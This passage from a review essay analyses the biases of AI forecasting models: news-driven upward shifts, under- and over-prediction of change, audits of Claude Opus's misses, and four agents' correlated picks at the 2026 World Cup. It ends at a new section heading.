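With news articles, the models' Brier scores worsened almost entirely because their average forecasts rose. Qwen's squared average signed error went from about 0.03 to 0.12, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the increase in its Brier score. For Hermes, the rise in this error accounts for the whole increase. If each model's forecasts had been lowered by a constant so that their average matched the 15% base rate, Qwen would have scored about 0.127 without news and 0.134 with it, and Hermes about 0.119 and 0.117. The articles therefore seem to have given these models little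 useful information, even apart from the upward bias.

Qwen's calibration error with news, the average size of the gap between forecasts and outcomes across the bins, was 0.343. This almost exactly equals its average signed error, which is possible only if forecasts were too high in practically every bin. Hedging does not fit this pattern, because it would have made forecasts above 50% too low. A bias toward yes and an exaggerated expectation of change both remain possible explanations.

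### Coverage as evidence

Lu and Zhang suggest that the models treat any article on the topic as strong evidence that the event will happen. In the ordinary runs, for example, Qwen was badly wrong on questions about a reported apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump and a media deal between ESPN and the NFL, where real news coverage suggested the wrong outcome.

An article is evidence for an event only to the extent that similar articles are more common before events that happen than before events that don't. Suppose an event has a 15% chance, and similar articles appear before 80% of the events that happen and 60% of those that don't. Seeing one should multiply the odds by 80/60, which raises the probability to 19%. Raising it to 49% would require such articles to be more than five times as common before events that happen. A forecaster who uses news well should also lower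 some forecasts, because a lack of expected coverage is evidence too. If the forecasts were right on average without the news, their average over many questions should stay about the same with it.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers some evidence that small models rely heavily on the text they are given. An 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the retrieved passages mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. But questions whose correct answer already appears in the news are probably easier even without the passages.

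Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters revised their forecasts too little in response to news. They gave the models one news item about a Metaculus question and compared the change in each forecast with the change in the community's. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because revisions can be too small and still be upward more often than they should be. The Metaculus users may also have been reacting to more than the one item the models saw.

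Lu and Zhang's other evidence for their explanation is weaker. The average forecast was 0.20 for questions with no articles left after the relevance filter and 0.46 for those with three to five. They describe this as a bias that grows with the number of documents, but the two groups contained different questions. A proposal that nobody has reported on in two months may well be less likely to succeed than one in the headlines, so a sensible forecaster's average would also show some of this increase. Comparing the same 500 questions with and without news avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the number of articles matters.

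One of the two partial remedies tested was a prompt telling Qwen that most such questions resolve no and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence for it. Metaculus similarly advises its bots to favour the status quo. With this prompt, Qwen's average forecast fell from 0.49 to 0.39 and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, still worse than the 0.159 it achieved with no news and no warning.

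That run also used a stricter relevance filter and at most five articles instead of ten, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement. Lu and Zhang also didn't test the prompt without news. The prompt may simply lower every forecast, which would help on a question set where 15% resolve yes but could hurt on one where most do.

The other remedy was to have Qwen make a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and take the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to removing the bias caused by reading many articles together, but they don't give the average forecast for this run, and including the forecast without news could also have helped.

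A different approach is to train the model to search. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose calibration error fell by 31% after such training, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The training also changed how the model forecast, so the improvement can't be attributed to reading less.

### Rumours, headlines and a trucking show

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested larger models on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six topics. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question both without news and with up to ten news snippets.

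The models' average accuracy on yes-or-no answers barely changed, from 64% without news to 62% with it. With news, accuracy rose on finance (47% to 59%) and sports (52% to 59%), fell on entertainment (63% to 49%), technology (68% to 58%) and geopolitics (85% to 80%), and hardly changed on politics. Each topic had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, and most of these differences could be chance. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did better with news in four topics and no worse in the rest.

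Their Brier scores are less reliable. They prompted the models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 without specifying what the confidence referred to. In their examples, one model answers no with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like a probability of yes, and another answers no with 0.85, which looks like confidence in no. This may be why GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news and still had a Brier score of 0.40.

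Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and describe three ways in which news led them astray:

- **Rumour overweighting.** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered no. With news, it read headlines from April and May that called an increase to 150% likely, and switched to yes. The increase didn't happen.
- **Recency bias.** Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model without news answered no, reasoning that the index was near a ceiling and had few trading days left. After reading about record highs, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.54. The answer was no.
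- **Definition drift.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model without news correctly took MATS to be a recurring academic programme and answered yes. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, where registration opens months earlier, and the model switched to no.

The first two errors raised the forecast and the third lowered it. Mistaking one thing for another could push a forecast either way, but rumours and exciting headlines are usually about things that might happen, so they are more likely to raise it. Karkar and Chopra don't count how often each error occurred or report average forecasts, so their examples show how news could make a model overestimate the chance of an event, but not that it usually does.

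### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to compare frontier models' average forecasts on resolved questions with and without news. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of direction, using mid-sized and large models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini predicted Polymarket prices a week ahead in 65 markets on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would control a particular place by a given date. When the models were given a description of the market and its current price, their forecasts averaged 2.0 points above the later price. This rose to 3.4 points when they were also given English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments. The increase was 0.5 points for Flash, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 2.4 for Pro.

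These effects are small, and news was only part of the added material. News alone accounted for between a fifth and three fifths of the increase in the models' errors. The added material did not cause this harm on 46 markets about diplomacy and sanctions, so the models don't generally raise their forecasts after reading.

Khandoga and colleagues put more weight on their finding that when the material moved a forecast toward capture, the move was wrong 64–72% of the time. They compare this with 50%, which is too strict a benchmark. Only three of the 65 markets resolved yes, and the price of an unlikely event usually drifts down and occasionally jumps. Upward revisions could therefore be wrong most of the time and still be right on average.

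Accuracy provides some indirect evidence about frontier models. A large upward shift in forecasts should hurt scores on questions that mostly resolve no, as it did for Qwen and Hermes. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at five points in the life of 150 Kalshi markets, 27% of which resolved yes. Web search improved every model's overall score, so if it also raised their forecasts, the harm was smaller than the benefit of the information.

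Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions with a forecast date of July 1, 2026. Searching the news improved the Brier scores of all eight models that could search, and the calibration of seven. This is weaker evidence against an upward shift, because 62% of the questions resolved yes, so higher forecasts might have improved the scores. But news also improved the scores of all three models that the researchers ran on 300 Polymarket questions from March, of which 22% resolved yes. Two of those three models were among the eight.

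Calibration error also limits how large a lean can be, since the average signed error cannot exceed it. GPT-6 Astra's calibration error with news was 0.058, so its average forecast was within about six points of the share of questions that resolved yes. For Claude Opus 5.5 the limit is 11 points. Neither model could have had a lean close to Qwen's 34 points on these questions. Hedging could still partly hide a modest lean toward yes, because it lowers the average forecast when most questions resolve yes.

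News helps on different topics in different studies. The table gives the change in average accuracy reported by Karkar and Chopra, the change in average Brier Index (higher is better) reported by Wang and colleagues, and the number of models that improved in Lee, Mostafa and Shastri's test.

| Topic | Accuracy, four models (points) | Brier Index, eight models | Models that improved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
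| Finance | +12 | +4.3 | 5 |
| Sports | +7 | +0.6 | 10 |
| Politics | +1 | +2.1 | 3 |
| Geopolitics | −5 | −0.7 | – |
| Technology | −10 | +6.3 | 4 |
| Entertainment or culture | −14 | +5.4 | – |

Disagreement is sharpest on technology and entertainment. Wang and colleagues suggest that their questions on these topics often asked whether an announced release would happen on schedule, and that the answers were on company and industry websites. Search quality and the choice of questions may matter more than the topic.

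Individual cases show frontier models making errors in both directions. When asked whether India would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by September 15, all eight models gave 40% or less after searching an archive of news and Wikipedia pages. With web search instead, four rose to between 50% and 75%. Two of those four cited a possible launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the programme's head that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. India did not launch the flight by the deadline. News lowered every model's forecast that the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness. When the models could use both sources, they all gave 35% or less, but the Mint released such a coin.

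News can also leave a shared error uncorrected. All eight models gave a probability of 72% to 99% that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, whether or not they could search. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Searches mostly returned the same industry consensus, and the models that also found pessimistic forecasts dismissed them as unlikely.

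## Cases where models expected too little change

Several studies from 2026 report that language models expected scientific discoveries too late or underrated the chances of military strikes and diplomatic breakthroughs. These errors suggest that models do not generally expect too much change. Models had already made some errors of this kind in the simulated strategy game, where their upper estimates were too low.

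### Scientific results that came sooner than forecast

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. Most of the events are results published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or prominent AI papers.

Some of the questions asked whether a method would show a particular result by a given month. The researchers paired true claims with altered versions that added a condition or raised a threshold to make the expected answer no. After filtering, the answer was yes for 43% of the questions, so always answering no would have been right on 57% of the full set. On events after their training cutoffs, the models were right 45% to 53% of the time.

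The models' habits explain most of these scores:

| Model | Yes to true claims | Yes to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% |

Each model answered yes about equally often to true and altered claims, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Three models answered yes far too rarely, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 did so too often.

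A low share of yes answers is weak evidence that a model underrates scientific progress, because the claims being forecast are so specific. One question asked whether a certain type of opioid compound would strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because this exact finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline, which was sensible for anyone who didn't know a paper reporting it existed.

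The expected answers to the altered claims are also doubtful. One altered claim added "below 2 nm" to a published finding about metal particles. Wu and colleagues counted a yes as wrong because the abstract doesn't mention that size, but the finding could still hold for particles that small. Even with unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4 answered only 60% of a sample of the questions correctly, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the questions themselves.

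The models were also overconfident. Their calibration errors on these questions ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, and GPT-5.4 was 70% confident on average but right half the time. This confidence was in whichever answer a model gave, so it isn't evidence that the models leaned toward yes or no.

The evidence that models expected too little change comes mainly from another set of questions, about the month in which a result would appear. For events after their training cutoffs, all six models predicted dates that were too late on average.

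| Model | Training cutoff | Median error (months late) | Date score | Score for a constant date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 12 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

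The date score is *e*^(−0.1*d*) for an error of *d* months. It is 1 for the exact month, 0.55 for an error of six months and 0.30 for an error of a year. The last column is the score for always answering with the average date of the events after that model's cutoff, and it is higher than the model's own score in every case.

The constant date has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known the average in advance. GPT-5.4's events all fell in the seven months from September 2025 to March 2026. Someone who always names the middle month is never more than three months off. If the events are spread evenly, the score is

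(1 + 2 × 0.905 + 2 × 0.819 + 2 × 0.741) / 7 = 0.85,

almost exactly the published 0.86. The baseline's high score therefore reflects how short the period was. Llama 3.3 also benefited from the choice of period. It often answered mid-2025, which happened to be near the middle of its sample.

The short period also makes late forecasts almost inevitable, because the sample includes only events that had happened by March 2026. Suppose that each of many possible results is equally likely to appear in any of the next 48 months. A good single guess for each is about month 24, but for the results that appear in the first seven months, that guess will be about 20 months late on average.

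Human forecasts are not a neutral standard either. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people have an incentive to forecast events too early. A forecaster who correctly predicts an early event is rewarded when it happens, while one who correctly predicts that nothing will happen must wait until the deadline. The paper also reports strong evidence from a forecasting tournament that people act on this incentive.

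Setting questions before anyone knows the answers avoids choosing events by outcome. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. But this is only one question, and questions whose events happen early resolve first, so the first results tend to overrepresent this kind of error.

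### An audit of Claude's worst forecasts

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a study by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested four AI agents on 1,417 questions about the last quarter of 2025. The agents searched a stored copy of the web from the time as they answered. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate. Expert human forecasters examined 130 of its worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. The researchers ran the agent twice and kept only errors it repeated.

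In one kind of error, Opus imagined the most extreme version of an event, explained correctly why that was unlikely, and then gave the same low probability to any version of the event. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes a question about whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between October 15 and December 31. Opus gave 15%, citing Venezuela's air defences, opposition in Congress and analysts' view that there were too few troops for a full invasion. On December 24 the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, and the question resolved yes.

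Opus's reasons applied mostly to a large attack, but the question covered strikes of any size. If a bombing campaign has a 5% chance, a single raid on a military target 10% and a covert strike on an empty site 10%, and only one can happen, the chance of a strike is 25%. Arguments against a bombing campaign can lower that total by at most 5 points. Opus did consider a covert CIA operation, but assumed it would not involve an air strike.

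FutureSearch reports the same mistake in a forecast about nuclear inspections in Iran. Opus gave a 7% chance that inspectors would visit any site other than the Bushehr power plant. Its reasoning focused on the breakdown in relations over the bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors had been quietly visiting undamaged sites since August.

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes how Opus gave a UN ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of being adopted. Opus had worked out the likely route, in which the United States would sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan. It had also found a precedent and noted that Russia had publicly supported the plan. The Security Council adopted the resolution on November 17 by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions.

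The 8% forecast is hard to reconcile with that analysis. If such a resolution had an 80% chance of passing once the United States proposed it, 8% overall would imply only a 10% chance that the United States would propose it. Opus seems to have discounted its own conclusion. Yang and colleagues found similar caution on prediction markets, where most models gave more conservative probabilities than the market prices they had been given.

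FutureSearch and Liptay and colleagues describe ten forecasts in detail between them:

| Event | Opus's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| US strike inside Venezuela | 15% | Yes |
| UN ceasefire resolution | 8% | Yes |
| Inspection at an Iranian site other than Bushehr | 7% | Yes |
| Direct talks between Israel and Lebanon | 3% | Yes |
| Direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments | 10% | Yes |
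| More than 1.3 million votes in New York's mayoral election | 25% | Yes |
| Brazilian lower house passes a recycling and reuse bill | 30% | Yes |
| Argentine peso falls by at least 8% | 85% | No |
| EU amends its Iran nuclear sanctions again | 95% | No |
| Nigerian university lecturers begin a new strike | 72% | No |

In the peso forecast, Opus expected too much change. The currency had lost 6.5% in five days, and Opus expected it to keep falling. President Milei's party then won the midterm elections, the peso rallied, and it ended the year down about 5%. Opus reasoned similarly in the EU forecast. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the EU had amended its sanctions every two to three months in 2025, and Opus expected another amendment even though a comprehensive package in September had removed the need for one. In both cases Opus relied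 too much on a recent pattern of activity. A model that underestimates how likely a pattern is to break can therefore give too much probability to yes.

### What choosing the misses does to the evidence

Seven of the ten forecasts were too low, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster could produce a similar list. Suppose it gives 800 events a 10% chance and 200 events a 90% chance, and 80 of the unlikely events happen while 20 of the likely ones don't. Its average signed error is zero, yet 80 of its 100 bad misses are forecasts that were too low. When most questions resolve no, a list of the worst misses will make a good forecaster seem to expect too little change.

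Statisticians know this problem from forecasts of financial crises and other disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes can discredit even the most skilful forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) instead recommends the usual calibration check, which groups forecasts by the probability given.

Liptay and colleagues measured calibration across the whole question set, and Opus was well calibrated. The reliability component of its Brier score was 0.005, so its average signed error was at most about 7 percentage points in either direction. They also describe the agents' calibration curves as sagging, as human forecasters' curves do. If the curves sag below the diagonal, events happened less often than the agents forecast, which is the opposite of what the list of misses suggests.

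To guard against hindsight, Liptay and colleagues built a more accurate forecaster and chose some of the audited cases because Opus had scored much worse on them than this forecaster had. The better forecaster gave the Brazilian bill 70% and the Nigerian strike 30%, so better forecasts were possible at the time. But the scores depend on what happened, so this method still favours questions on which the better forecaster was lucky. Picking the questions on which the two disagreed most, whatever the outcome, would be fairer. The audit is good evidence that Opus sometimes answers a narrower question than the one it was given, but it doesn't show that Opus generally forecasts too little change.

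### Armed conflicts in the news and out of it

The direction of the models' errors varied by country in a test of conflict forecasting. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o a country's name and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. The 660 test cases came from 22 countries, grouped by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9.

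Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in all 120 cases from the most-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland). The published precision and recall figures imply the number of yes answers in every group:

| News coverage | Cases | Escalations | Llama's yes answers | GPT-4o's yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 210 | 53 (25%) | 210 (100%) | 145 (69%) |
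| Medium | 330 | 74 (22%) | 211 (64%) | 128 (39%) |
| High | 120 | 5 (4%) | 35 (29%) | 0 (0%) |

When asked whether deaths would escalate in Israel, Llama answered yes for all 30 periods and GPT-4o answered no for all 30. Deaths escalated in one of those periods. In the little-covered countries, however, both models predicted far too many escalations. GPT-4o's "no" answers in the most-covered countries are weak evidence that it expected too little change, because a forecaster who correctly gave each case a 4% chance of escalation would also answer no every time.

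Nemkova concludes that the models classify countries instead of forecasting. The pattern fits that description, though the models had little else to base a forecast on. A simple statistical model did better, but it had recent death counts that the language models lacked.

In a second test, the prompt included the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. Nemkova reports that this made the forecasts for little-covered countries worse, based on a drop in both models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But the models' tendency to predict too many escalations in those countries almost disappeared. Llama's share of yes answers fell from 100% to about 33% and GPT-4o's from 69% to about 20%, compared with an actual escalation rate of 25%. The models still could not tell which months would have escalations. In the most-covered countries, the same information raised GPT-4o's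 yes answers from none to about 27, when only five escalations occurred.

### Whether larger models overrate growth

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models often do worse on fast-growing series, because they expect growth to continue for too long. This is some evidence against one possible explanation for a model dating discoveries too late, that it doesn't appreciate how fast things grow. If that were the reason, more capable models might be expected to do better on these series.

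About 30 models received the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and forecast percentiles of later values. In each epidemic, a public-health intervention then ended the growth. More capable models made worse forecasts (rank correlation −0.62 between capability and accuracy). They extrapolated the exponential growth in their upper estimates, while their lower estimates hardly changed. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61), so the drop alone doesn't explain the result.

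The researchers found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose these episodes because the growth had ended, so any forecast that extrapolated it was bound to be too high. In one forecast of Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its central estimates still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

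Measles is a better test because Merrill and colleagues did not choose the seasons by severity. Across 1,339 series of weekly cases, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41), again because their upper estimates were high.

This seems to contradict the measles test by Lee and colleagues, in which outcomes usually exceeded the models' 75th percentile. Both findings can be true, because the measles result counts how often forecasts were too low, while the other also reflects how far off they were. A forecast can be too low by at most the true number of cases, but it can be too high by any amount. If a model's forecasts are 500 cases too low in nine states and 50,000 too high in a tenth, they are usually too low, but their average error is +4,550. Five of the models had average error scores above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, which suggests that a few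 very large overestimates dominated their results.

Models make a milder version of this error on simple series without explosive growth. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that large models estimated the persistence of deviations from the average about correctly when forecasting the next few values, but overestimated it over longer horizons. Smaller models overestimated it even in the short term, as people do.

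### What decides the direction

The same model can answer yes too rarely on one type of question and too often on another. GPT-4o answered yes to about 22% of the scientific claims, although 43% were supposedly true. It answered yes to 41% of the conflict questions, but only 20% of the cases escalated. On Spiro's Metaculus questions, its forecasts were 12 points too high.

The form of the question affects the forecast even when the event is the same. Llama 3.3 answered yes to 93% of the true scientific claims, and in the published examples the deadline was the month in which the result appeared. When asked for a date, it typically gave one four months after that. A forecaster who expects a result by December should not also expect it the following April. The test with dates showed that Llama expects too little change, but a test with yes-or-no questions would have shown the opposite.

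Other information in the prompt can also change the direction of the error. News articles raised the forecasts of the small models that Lu and Zhang tested, while three numbers about past violence lowered the conflict forecasts for countries with little coverage. In the measles test, telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the more capable models' disadvantage at 20 weeks (from −0.50 to −0.08). Cho and Koshiyama found with paired questions that models also differ when the wording is identical.

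Extrapolation does more harm over longer horizons. Following the trend is usually right over two weeks, but over 20 weeks the trend may have ended, and the models that followed it most closely make the largest errors.

When a model expects patterns to continue, the direction of its errors depends on how those patterns break during the period tested. All ten of the published Opus forecasts concern the last quarter of 2025, and two concern the same confrontation between the United States and Venezuela. In a calmer quarter, Opus could have predicted strikes and resolutions that never came. FutureSearch has since built a larger benchmark, which Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes as 1,907 resolved questions, including 392 with numerical answers. Researchers could use it to compare yes-or-no and numerical forecasts by the same agents.

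## Four AI agents at the 2026 World Cup

When several models give the same answer, each one may not be a separate confirmation. The 2026 football World Cup is a good place to check this because bookmakers published odds for every match, which provide a strong outside forecast to compare with the models' answers.

### One tournament, four agents and the odds

*WC2026-Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports forecasts of all 104 matches by four AI agents: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok. Before each match, each agent searched the web, gave the probability of a win for each team and of a draw, and could place a virtual bet. Every match took place after the models' training ended.

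The researchers also turned bookmakers' odds into probabilities. Odds of 1.40 return $1.40 for every $1 staked, so they imply a probability of 1/1.40, or 71%. For the opening match between Mexico and South Africa, the odds were 1.40 for a Mexican win, 4.60 for a draw and 8.00 for a South African win. These imply probabilities of 71%, 22% and 12.5%, which add up to about 106% because the bookmaker builds in a margin. Dividing each figure by the total gives 68%, 21% and 12%. Claude's forecast was 66%, 21% and 13%, and Mexico won 2–0.

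The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for the three possible results. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.667.

| Forecaster | Correct top picks out of 104 | Brier score, 72 group matches | Brier score, 32 knockout matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 0.489 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 0.493 | 0.429 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 0.485 | 0.477 |
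| Grok | 71 | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| Betting market | 71 | 0.486 | 0.431 |

The agents' top picks were right 65% to 68% of the time, and all four agents made the same pick in 96 of the 104 matches (92%). Their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. The market had a Brier score of 0.469 and the best agent had 0.471. No agent beat the market, but a gap of 0.002 is far too small to show that the market was better.

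The accuracy figures may be slightly too high. Ding and colleagues meant to score the result after 90 minutes, as bookmakers do, but they counted only four knockout matches as draws, the ones that went to penalties. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Arena*, found that seven knockout matches were level after 90 minutes. The three that didn't go to penalties, including the final, were decided in extra time. If an agent picked all three winners, its accuracy is about three percentage points too high.

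### What four matching votes seem to be worth

Suppose each match has two possible results and four independent forecasters are each right 67% of the time. The chance that all four are right is 0.67⁴, or 0.202, and the chance that all four are wrong is 0.33⁴, or 0.012. They would agree in about 21% of matches, and when they agreed, they would be right about 94% of the time (0.202/0.214).

The real agents agreed more than four times as often as that, but their agreement was a much weaker sign that they were right. The published accuracies imply that 137 of their 416 picks were wrong. At most 32 of the wrong picks were in the eight split matches, which leaves at least 105, so all four agents must have been wrong together in at least 27 matches. Every split match had at least one wrong pick, so at most 129 were in the other matches, and all four agents can't have been wrong together in more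 than 32. The agents were therefore right in 64 to 69 of the 96 matches on which they agreed, or 67% to 72%.

(Ding and colleagues show eight matches that all four agents got wrong. Those eight cannot be the total for the tournament. They are probably the knockout matches alone, since each agent missed nine of those.)

Agreement among all four agents therefore gave a user very little extra information. A single agent's pick was right about 67% of the time, and a unanimous pick at most 72%. Anyone who trusted the 94% would have overestimated a unanimous pick's chance of being right by 22 to 27 percentage points. If two thirds of the unanimous picks were right, a forecast of 94% on each would have had a Brier score of 0.30 on the ordinary yes-or-no scale, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

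Wang, Bian and colleagues ran a similar test on the same matches with six models, including the same versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, but asked for a single result instead of probabilities. The models agreed in 76% of matches and were right 63.9% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, and always backing the bookmaker's favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time. These figures differ by only one or two matches, so the majority vote was about as accurate as backing the favourite.

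### Testing for a bias toward favourites

The agents almost always backed the favourite and were often wrong together. This does not by itself show a shared bias, because four perfect forecasters would also all pick the most likely result and all be wrong when an upset happened. The calculation that gives 94% does not account for this shared luck.

The agents' favourites won more often than the agents forecast, whereas a bias toward favourites would have made them win less often than forecast. In the first 94 matches, Claude gave its top pick an average probability of 60%, and the pick was right 67% of the time. The bookmakers' favourite had an average probability of 61% and won 69% of the time. Claude's probabilities implied about 56 correct picks, and it made 63, a difference of about one and a half standard errors that could be due to chance. All four agents and the market were underconfident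 over the whole tournament, most likely because it had slightly fewer upsets than anyone could have expected.

The probabilities were therefore much less misleading than the vote count. If two thirds of the unanimous picks were right, a forecast of 60% on each would have had a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 94%.

A unanimous pick can look near-certain even when the team has only about a 50% chance of winning. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 13 AI systems, reports that every system picked the Netherlands to beat Japan, and 12 of them predicted the same score, 2–1. The market odds gave the Netherlands a 47% chance of winning, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 50%. The match ended 2–2. All 13 systems also picked Spain to beat Cape Verde, and this time the market was confident too, giving Spain an 89% chance. That match ended 0–0.

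Most of the shared misses were draws. Claude picked the wrong result in 26 of the 72 group matches, and 19 of those matches were drawn. Wang, Bian and colleagues found a similar pattern in their six models, which they describe as under-committing to draws. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, and 27 occurred.

That conclusion doesn't follow from single picks. A draw can be fairly likely in every match and still almost never be the most likely result, so even a forecaster with perfect probabilities would predict far too few draws if it could name only one result per match. The odds on the group matches implied about 16 draws, but by those odds a draw was the most likely result in only two matches. Claude's probabilities also implied about 16 draws, although it picked a draw only once. There were 20 draws, about one standard error more than Claude's probabilities implied.

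The same objection applies to goals. The six models' predicted scores added up to fewer goals than the 303 that the teams scored, an average of 2.9 per match. But the most likely score usually contains fewer goals than the average, because rare results such as a 7–1 win raise the average without changing the most likely score. If one team can expect 1.7 goals and the other 1.2, and their goals follow the usual Poisson distribution, the most likely score is 1–1, which is two goals compared with an average of 2.9.

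### Agreement through the odds

The agents could have reached the same forecasts by copying them from other sources. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast. It often quoted the odds, removed the bookmaker's margin and compared the result with its own estimate. In the first 94 matches, its probability for its top pick differed from the market's by 2.4 percentage points on average. Claude also relied heavily on published forecasts from the sports-data company Opta.

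If four agents all read the same odds and stay close to them, their agreement shows only that they share a source. The effective number of forecasters is then close to one, because all four are mostly repeating the market's forecast. An agent adds information only where it differs from the odds and turns out to be right.

Claude's top pick differed from the bookmakers' favourite in two of the first 94 matches, and the bookmakers were right both times. In one, Claude gave Panama a slightly better chance than Ghana because Opta's model did, and Ghana won 1–0. Two matches are weak evidence, but all four agents also lost money on their virtual bets against the market favourite. Staking the same amount on the favourite in every match would have earned more than any of the agents did.

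Gemini fits this account less well. Ding and colleagues found that it mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its picks were nearly the same as the other agents'. It may have used odds without mentioning them, since the researchers looked for words in its written explanations and could not see everything that influenced it. It may have read match previews by writers who had looked at the odds. Or it may have used rankings, injuries and recent results, which bookmakers also use, and reached the same conclusions.

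*Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026) offers some evidence for the last possibility. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro two roles for the final 56 matches of the tournament, one relying mainly on performance statistics and the other on news about injuries, tactics and press conferences. They told it not to use betting odds in either role. For each match, it named the three most likely scores with their probabilities, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses.

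| Forecaster | Average points per match | Exact score among the three named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, news | 1.066 | 23 of 56 |
| Gemini, statistics | 1.009 | 20 of 56 |
| Betting market | 1.033 | 23 of 56 |
| Most common football scores | 0.607 | 14 of 56 |

Gemini came close to the market in both roles, so it may not have needed the odds. But the ban was only an instruction, and Gemini could still search Google, where it could easily have found previews that quoted the odds or drew on them.

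The two roles also produced similar forecasts, even though each copy of the model had different information. They shared at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches, though some overlap was inevitable because only a few scores are common in football. Varghese and colleagues then had another copy criticise both forecasts and a further copy combine them. The combined forecast averaged 1.030 points, less than the news role alone.

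Even if Gemini did reach its forecasts without the odds, its agreement with the market would only weakly confirm them, because both could be relying on the same information, such as injury reports. Agreement would be a check on Gemini's reasoning but not on that information. A fairer test would compare the same models on the same matches with and without the odds, and block every page that mentions the odds in the runs without them.

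### Copied prices on ForecastBench

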